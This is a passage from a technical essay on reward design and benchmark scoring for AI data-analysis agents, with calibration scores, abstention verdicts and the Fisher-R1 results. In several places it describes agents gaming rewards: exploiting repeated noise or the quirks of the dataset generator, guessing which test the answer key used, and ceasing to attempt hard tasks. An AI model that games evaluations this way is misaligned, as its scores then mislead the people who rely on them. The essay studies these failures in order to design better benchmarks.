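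$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} \pi_i\left(c-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The answer is already fixed when the program computes this loss, so the model cannot lower it by answering badly on purpose.

The method used 2,000 training examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors. It reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA, and from 0.23 to 0.13 on average across four unfamiliar datasets. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA, so a good result with one model is weak evidence about how well the method works on another.

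Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to state confidence in answers by GPT-4o, whose parameters they could not change. The Llama model's average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This may be the most practical version for data analysis, since many users work with commercial agents they cannot retrain.

### The cost in accuracy

In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared several of these methods on the same models and found that RLCR can reduce accuracy more than its inventors reported. In their own method, RL-ARC, the model reports its confidence $q$ in its answer and its confidence $r$ in its reasoning. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a further penalty, which is proportional to $(q-r)^2$ if the answer is right and to $r^2$ if it is wrong.

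The table compares three models that they trained on mathematics. Accuracy is for mathematics tests, and calibration error is for unfamiliar tasks.

| Model | Accuracy: right-or-wrong / RLCR / RL-ARC | Calibration error: right-or-wrong / RLCR / RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% / 55% / 57% | 0.50 / 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% / 66% / 66% | 0.48 / 0.22 / 0.17 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59% / 52% / 57% | 0.53 / 0.28 / 0.19 |

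In theory, RLCR doesn't reduce accuracy, because the best policy always gives the most likely answer. But the Llama model's accuracy fell by seven points. Training evidently doesn't always produce that policy, so developers have to measure the effect on accuracy for each model.

RL-ARC's better calibration can be explained by its extra penalty pushing confidence down, rather than by Lee and Lee's explanation that confidence in the reasoning supplies useful information. The penalty makes the reward improper, meaning that a model does best by stating less confidence than it has, because lowering both numbers reduces the penalty. If both parts of the penalty had a weight of 1, a model that believed 50% should state 40%. Understating confidence improves calibration when every model is overconfident, as they were here on unfamiliar tasks, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.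 Qwen2.5-7B's results fit this explanation. Its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was 0.54 with both methods, so RL-ARC seems to have lowered its confidence without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

All these models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they answered short questions without analysing a dataset. A model that is unsure who won a prize lacks a fact that somebody else knows, whereas nobody with the same data could do better than 50% at an observed difference of 0.15 in the running example. The guessing game comes closest to that situation, and the trained model barely beat a constant in it.

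### Fisher-R1

Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1, an agent that analyses data. Its 8,642 synthetic training tasks cover 27 statistical methods. Each task combines a method with a cover story, a sample size and an effect that is null, borderline or medium. Borderline effects are sized so that the result could easily be significant or not. The researchers started with a 7- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, trained it to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it on the synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning.

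The reward compares the agent's p-value $\hat p$ with the p-value $p^*$ from a reference test. It converts each to a z score, the number of standard errors from zero that would give that p-value, and caps both at 5:

$$R = 0.9\,e^{-|z(\hat p)-z(p^*)|} + 0.1 \times (\text{1 if the decision at the 5\% level matches, otherwise 0})$$

An attempt that contains no code or no readable answer receives no reward. Suppose the reference p-value is 0.048, as it is for a difference of 0.28 in the running example. An agent that reports 0.06 gets the decision wrong but receives a reward of 0.82, because the z scores are only 0.1 apart. An agent that reports 0.01 gets the decision right but receives only 0.60. The reward therefore depends much more on the strength of the evidence than on which side of 0.05 the reported p-value falls, which is sensible.

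P-Bench, the set of 425 tests on real data, has 203 easy tasks and 222 hard ones. The hard tasks need more specialised methods or contain damaged data. A strict success requires the right decision and a z score within 0.5 of the reference.

| Model | Easy: decision right | Easy: strict | Hard: decision right | Hard: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 79% | 41% | 52% | 24% |
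| Fisher-R1-14B | 87% | 64% | 66% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 65% | 58% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 54% | 47% | 26% |

Fisher-R1 clearly beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far larger model. Compared with GPT-5.4, it made better decisions on the hard tasks and worse ones on the easy tasks, and the strict scores were close. The best strict score on the hard tasks was only one in three. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

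Much of the improvement came from completing more tasks. Miao and colleagues inspected one run of the 7-billion-parameter version on each task. Training cut operational failures from 44% of tasks to 8%, while errors in choosing a method fell from 12% to 7%.

One task illustrates the judgment that the training was meant to develop. The agent must determine whether tumours with more mutations differ in purity, the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme tumours make a straight-line regression highly significant. GPT-5.4 identified these outliers but ran the regression anyway and reported an association. Fisher-R1 used a rank-based test, which extreme values hardly affect, and found no significant association.

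### Matching a test is not calibrated belief

Fisher-R1's reward does not score how likely the agent thinks an effect is, and it has no "cannot tell" option. When the difference in the running example is 0.15, an agent that reports the p-value of 0.29 and "fail to reject" gets full marks, even if it takes this to mean there is no effect.

The reward also gives the agent no reason to express doubt about the method. In one training task, a rank test gives a p-value of 0.018 and a t-test gives 0.071. An agent that isn't sure which test the answer key used has a higher expected reward if it reports the p-value more likely to be in the key than if it reports a value in between. The right-or-wrong reward creates the same incentive to guess.

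Changing this would not require new datasets, because the generating program already records whether each effect is null. The developer could score the agent's stated probability against that record.

### A combined reward for planted-effect tasks

Suppose the agent states the probability $q$ that the program planted an effect, gives a verdict and reports a p-value. If $a$ is 1 when the program planted an effect and 0 when it did not, a combined reward could be

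$$R = V - (q-a)^2 + w\,e^{-|z(\hat p)-z(p^*)|}$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong verdict and the threshold $t$ for "cannot tell". This version of the threshold penalty suits training because it stays between 0 and 1. If a wrong verdict instead lost 9 points, a few unlucky datasets could outweigh everything else. The last term, with a small weight $w$, keeps the statistics sound. The three terms don't conflict. For example, at a difference of 0.15, an agent gets the highest average reward by reporting a p-value of 0.29, a probability of 50% and "cannot tell".

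Because the maker fixes the event, even a log penalty would be safe from sabotage here.

The verdict term should not replace the stated probability. Damani and colleagues trained a model on a single threshold of 50% and gave it half a point for abstaining. When they later asked for its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. The model had learned only whether its chance of being correct was above or below 50%. They also warn that a model rewarded for abstaining may stop attempting difficult tasks and so never learn to solve them. The squared error counteracts this, because an agent that always states 50% loses 0.25 points per dataset, while one that analyses the data well loses about 0.10.

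A common detail of the training algorithm could undo all of this. The algorithm that Miao and colleagues used compares several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. On a planted-effect dataset, every attempt faces the same outcome. If the effect is present, higher stated probabilities earn more, and if it is absent, lower ones do. Without the division, the average push on the stated probability is proportional to

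$$p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$$

which moves $q$ towards the correct value. The division removes the factors $1-q$ and $q$, because they also appear in the standard deviation. If the attempts differ mainly in their stated probability, what remains is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p-1$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is above one half, however high $q$ already is. At a difference of 0.28, training would push the agent's confidence past 88% towards 100%. A proper score would then teach the same exaggeration as a linear one. Damani and colleagues left the division out, and a developer training on planted effects should too. Alternatively, the developer can replace $a$ with the ideal analyst's probability where that can be computed, so that every attempt trains the agent towards the right number.

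### What the agent could learn instead

Training rewards any strategy that scores well on the generator's datasets, even if it relies on facts that are true only of those datasets. The most obvious such fact is the share of null datasets. An agent trained where half the datasets contain an effect will learn to state an 88% probability of an effect when it observes a difference of 0.28. If a researcher then uses the agent on questions where only one in ten has an effect, the correct probability for that difference is 44%, and the error adds 0.19 to the expected Brier score.

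Testing at the training share would never reveal this. Damani and colleagues saw a similar coincidence on CommonsenseQA, where all their models got about 90% of the easy questions right. The model trained on the right-or-wrong reward gave confidences of 85–100% on everything, so it looked well calibrated there.

The developer can vary the share of datasets that contain an effect during training and state it in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't state the share, the agent can only learn the average. Stating it may not be enough, because the model trained by Wu and colleagues ignored the threshold in its prompt. A safer method is to train at 50% and have a program adjust the agent's confidence afterward. The agent's 88% means odds of about 7 to 1. If one dataset in ten contains an effect, the program multiplies these odds by 1/9, which gives 7 to 9, or 44%. This works only if the agent was calibrated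 at the training share.

Training could also teach the agent to recognise the program that generates the datasets. Liu's agents exploited repeated noise in the return series without being trained to, and an agent with thousands of rewarded attempts is more likely to find such a flaw. If every planted effect is exactly 0.3, or if null datasets are made by shuffling columns that should be correlated, the agent can become very accurate without learning to weigh evidence. Some test datasets should therefore come from a separately written program that uses different effect sizes, noise and cover stories.

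Neither Miao and colleagues nor the question-answering studies trained a data-analysis agent on a reward like this. Researchers could test it directly by training two copies of one model on the Fisher-R1 tasks, one with the existing reward and one with the squared error added. Comparing the copies' Brier scores on new planted-effect datasets, with shares of nulls not used in training, would show whether the reward taught the agent to weigh evidence or only to state the generator's average.

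## A complete scoring scheme tried on simple strategies

The maker of the running example could score two answers from each agent. The first is the probability that the program added 0.3 to group B, scored with the Brier score. The second is a verdict, which earns 1 point if right, loses 3 if wrong and scores 0 if it is "cannot tell". The prompt includes both scoring rules, the size of the effect and the 50% chance that the program planted it.

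This scheme is only an illustration. The penalty of 3 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%. Before using any such scheme, the maker should work out what simple strategies would score, because if a lazy strategy scores well, an agent can score well without careful analysis.

### Verdict scores

In this table, the significance test reports an effect when the two-sided p-value is below 0.05.

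| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "Cannot tell" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with abstention | 70.6% | 5.7% | 23.6% | 0.53 |
| Best policy without abstention | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Significance test, then equivalence test (±0.3), otherwise "cannot tell" | 46.5% | 4.8% | 48.7% | 0.32 |
| Significance test, otherwise "cannot tell" | 28.2% | 2.5% | 69.3% | 0.21 |
| Significance test, otherwise "no effect" | 75.7% | 24.3% | 0% | 0.03 |
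| Always "cannot tell" | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Always "effect" | 50% | 50% | 0% | −1 |

An analyst who says "no effect" whenever a result is not significant is right about three times in four, but scores barely more than one who never looks at the data. The test misses 44% of planted effects, and reporting these as "no effect" lowers the score by an average of 0.65 points per dataset. False positives lower it by less than 0.08. After a non-significant result, there is a 31% chance that the program planted an effect. Under the penalty, answering "no effect" is worthwhile only if that chance is below 25%, so each of these verdicts loses about a quarter of a point on average.

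Saying "cannot tell" instead raises the score to 0.21. The analyst still gets no points on null datasets, where the best policy gives the correct answer, "no effect", 71% of the time. An equivalence test recovers some of those points.

The ranking of the strategies depends on the penalty for a wrong verdict. If that penalty were only 1 point, the analyst who says "no effect" after every non-significant result would score 0.51, and the one who says "cannot tell" would score 0.26.

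### Brier scores

| Stated probability of an effect | Average Brier score | Gap to the ideal analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal analyst's probability | 0.103 | 0 |
| 99% if the difference exceeds 0.15, otherwise 1% | 0.142 | 0.039 |
| One minus the two-sided p-value | 0.194 | 0.091 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.147 |

Using one minus the p-value as confidence is a natural mistake that loses more than half of the improvement the data could give over always saying 50%. On null datasets, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this strategy gives every probability from 0% to 100% equally often. Its average Brier score on those datasets is 0.33, which is worse than a constant 50% would get. It also ignores the direction of the difference, so it gives 95% even for a difference of −0.28, which almost rules out an effect.

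### The share of null datasets

An agent can score well without looking at the data if too many or too few datasets are null. With a penalty of 3, always answering "no effect" scores above zero when more than 75% of datasets are null, and always answering "effect" does so when fewer than 25% are. The share of null datasets should therefore be well inside the range of 25% to 75%.

If 90% of datasets are null, always saying "no effect" scores 0.60, and the best policy scores only 0.78. The analyst who says "no effect" after every non-significant result scores 0.65, which looks respectable only because there are few effects to miss.

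Planting an effect in 50% of the datasets is a sensible default. It maximizes the gap in score between always giving the same answer and answering well, and it lets the false-positive rate and the detection rate be estimated with about equal precision. Few researchers' questions will have real effects exactly half the time, so the maker should report the scores on null and planted datasets separately. Readers can then weight the scores by the share of real effects they expect, assuming the agent would answer each kind of dataset the same way at that share.

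Some null datasets should also tempt an agent to report an effect. Liu added 30 in which one candidate changed very slowly and its movements were correlated with the noise in returns, a combination that can bias a regression.

### Telling the agent the share

In the main test, the agent should know what share of the datasets are null, because otherwise its score depends on a guess. An analyst who calculates perfectly but assumes that half the datasets are null, when 90% are, averages 0.53, less than the 0.60 for always answering "no effect". That score wouldn't measure how well the analyst reads data.

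Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, used a simpler setting. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no state and six reports about it, three from each of two sources. The prompt gave everything needed to calculate the exact answer: the initial probability of the state, the reliability of the reports and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other.

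Their results also show a drawback of full disclosure. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol must have answered almost perfectly when the six reports were independent, because in a second condition both models followed a flawed rule whose answers have an average squared error of 0.044, and their error rose by the same amount. Strong agents could probably calculate the 88% in the running example just as easily, and the test would then measure whether they recognise a textbook problem.

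A second set of datasets, where agents aren't told what share contain a planted effect, would be closer to ordinary use. On that set, the maker can compare agents by how well their probabilities separate null from planted datasets, but should not treat an average probability that is too high or too low as poor reasoning.

### Choosing effect sizes

Testing abstention requires datasets in which even the ideal analyst cannot tell whether an effect was planted. The table shows how often such datasets occur with 100 rows per group when the program plants an effect of one announced size in half of all datasets.

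| Planted size | Ideal analyst says "cannot tell" | Best average verdict score | Best average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.87 | 0.03 |

How much a task tests abstention depends on the size of the planted effect divided by the standard error of the estimate. The standard error here is 0.14, so an effect of 0.1 tests little besides abstention, and an effect of 0.5 hardly tests it. Effects between about one and three standard errors give a useful mixture of cases where an agent should answer and cases where it should abstain. Liu's three planted signals were about 1.3, 1.9 and 2.7 standard errors from zero. Gunsilius and colleagues planted effects of 0.127 and 0.190 standard deviations in their trials of 2,000 people, or about 2.8 and 4.2 standard errors. A test planned in advance would detect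 the larger effect about 99% of the time, so those datasets test whether searching spoils an agent's inference more than whether the agent knows when to abstain.

If the program chooses among several sizes, the ideal analyst averages the odds over them:

$$\text{odds of an effect} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp\left(\frac{2\delta_j d-\delta_j^2}{0.04}\right)$$

where $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ are the possible sizes, all equally likely, and half the datasets are null. With sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the probability at a difference of 0.28 falls from 88% to 80%. At a difference of zero, it rises from 10% to 23%, because the data can hardly exclude an effect of 0.1. The analyst should then say "no effect" only when the difference is below about 0.02, unless the task counts effects as small as 0.1 as "no effect".

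### Reporting the gap to the ideal analyst

An average Brier score of 0.16 is the best possible when the planted effect is 0.2 but very poor when the effect is 0.5. Scoring agents by their gap to the ideal analyst removes this difference in difficulty.

The same correction removes luck from the scoring of verdicts. If the ideal analyst's probability of an effect is $p$, the verdict "effect" has an expected score of $4p-3$. At a difference of 0.28, this is 0.50, and the maker can award that amount whichever way the coin fell. "No effect" would get −2.50 and "cannot tell" would get 0.

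The experiment by Shao and colleagues shows why agents should be scored against the ideal analyst's answer and not on whether they follow a reference procedure. The flawed rule was to count only the first report from each source, which discards useful evidence when the reports are independent. A score for following the rule would have ranked the models in the wrong order. Opus 5.5 and Sol matched the rule's answer on all 744 problems and ended up further from the truth, while GPT-6 Luna matched it on only 165 and its squared error fell by 0.014.

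### Keeping the scores apart

Suppose one agent gives the best possible verdicts but states one minus the p-value as its confidence, while another states perfect probabilities but never abstains. Subtracting the Brier score from the verdict score gives the first agent 0.34 and the second 0.32. The totals are nearly the same, but the first agent needs recalibrating and the second needs a rule for when to abstain.

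The verdict and Brier scores are also on different scales. The ideal analyst beats "always 50% and cannot tell" by 0.53 on the verdict score but only 0.147 on the Brier score, so the verdict dominates a simple sum. If readers need a single number, the maker can divide each improvement by its maximum, fixed before the test, and average the two. The maker should rescale an interval score the same way, because it is in the outcome's units.

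On CausalDS, the causal reasoning benchmark, GPT-5.5's rank depends heavily on how its results are combined into one score. It had the third-highest pass rate of twelve agents on the realistic exam, but came eighth when Leban and colleagues averaged its ranks on three measures, and eleventh on their main score. The main score adds up the sizes of the errors, so it gives more weight to GPT-5.5's poor estimates and intervals. Leban and colleagues publish the components alongside both totals and warn that the largest group of tasks dominates the main score.

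### How many datasets

An agent with no false positives may simply not have seen enough null datasets. If its true false-positive rate is $r$, it has a chance of $(1-r)^n$ of making no false claim on $n$ of them. Setting this to 5% gives

$$r = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. It gives the upper 95% limit on the rate and works well when $n$ is above 30.

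| Null datasets, no false positives | Rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 300 | 1% |

Sol made no false claims on 110 null datasets when Liu told it to require 5% significance, but its true false-claim rate could still be nearly 3%. A flawless record is also hard to achieve, since an agent with a true rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making no false claims on 60 null datasets.

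Comparing two agents usually takes more datasets. If both analyse the same ones, the number needed for an 80% chance of a significant difference is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference in average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single dataset. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version and finds that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two language models can easily take about 1,000 questions.

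Showing that the best policy with abstention (0.53) beats the best one without it (0.42) takes about 1,800 datasets per agent if each agent analyses its own. If both analyse the same datasets, about 570 are enough, because the agents' scores differ only where one of them abstains. If the maker also scores verdicts by the ideal analyst's probability, about 40 are enough. This reduction is a good reason to choose a generating program simple enough for the maker to calculate that probability.

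A reasonable plan for the running example would be 300 null datasets and 100 datasets at each effect size (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). This would measure a false-positive rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points, and the detection rate at each effect size to within about 10 percentage points.

### Repeated runs

An agent's score also varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 combinations of model, settings and agent software ten times each on 500 programming tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in success rate. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation, and it lowered one model's success rate from 31% to 20%. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise, because the evaluator then measures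 a different system.

Averaging several runs helps, but for a planted-effect task a new dataset is a better use of each run. If $B$ is the variance between datasets in the agent's average score, $W$ is the variance between runs on the same dataset, and the agent analyses $n$ datasets $K$ times each, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{B + W/K}{n}$$

For a fixed total number of runs, this is lowest when $K$ is 1. Most benchmarks have a fixed list of tasks, so their users can only add runs. But a program that generates datasets can produce another one with almost no extra work.

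Liu estimated that differences between runs on the same data account for 26% of the variance in Opus's verdicts, 41% in Sol's and 46% in GPT-6.1 Terra's. For Terra, three runs per dataset would reduce the variance of its average by about 31%, while three times as many datasets would reduce it by 67%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting this split for every agent because it shows how consistent the agent is. A maker can estimate it by repeating a few of the datasets, as Liu did.

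Evaluators should not count those repeats as extra datasets. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073. Liu avoided this mistake by resampling whole datasets when calculating intervals for the matched comparisons.

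Datasets can also be related to each other. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled when the calculation accounted for the many questions that shared a passage. Gunsilius and colleagues made 102 null datasets from three published studies, 34 from each. These datasets give a precise false-positive rate for those three studies but a much less certain one for economics in general. Generating more datasets from one program has the same limit, so the maker should write several programs.

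### What the scheme cannot catch

The scheme scores answers, so an invalid analysis that reaches the right answer gets full marks. Rewolinski and colleagues saw an agent misread large p-values as evidence for an effect. The same mistake on a dataset with a planted effect would have earned the agent a point. Over many datasets it would lose more points than it gained, but its average score would not show which of its correct verdicts came from a sound analysis.

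Rerunning the agent's code on new datasets with the same planted effect, as Gunsilius and colleagues did, can expose some of these cases without further calls to the model. If an analysis rarely finds the effect again, or finds one just as often on null datasets, the original verdict was probably luck. Rerunning the code won't catch a sound analysis whose output the agent misread, so someone also has to compare the written conclusion with the results.

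An agent may also find a clue that the maker left by accident, such as the repeated noise in Liu's earlier datasets. Nobody can beat the ideal analyst on average using only the intended evidence, so an agent that clearly scores higher than the ideal analyst has probably found such a leak. A weaker agent could use the same leak and still score below the ideal analyst, and then the leak would not be detectable from the scores.

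Faults that the generated datasets never trigger will also go unnoticed. An agent that never checks for duplicate rows loses no points if no dataset contains any. The maker can find such a fault only by planting duplicates or by reading the agent's code.
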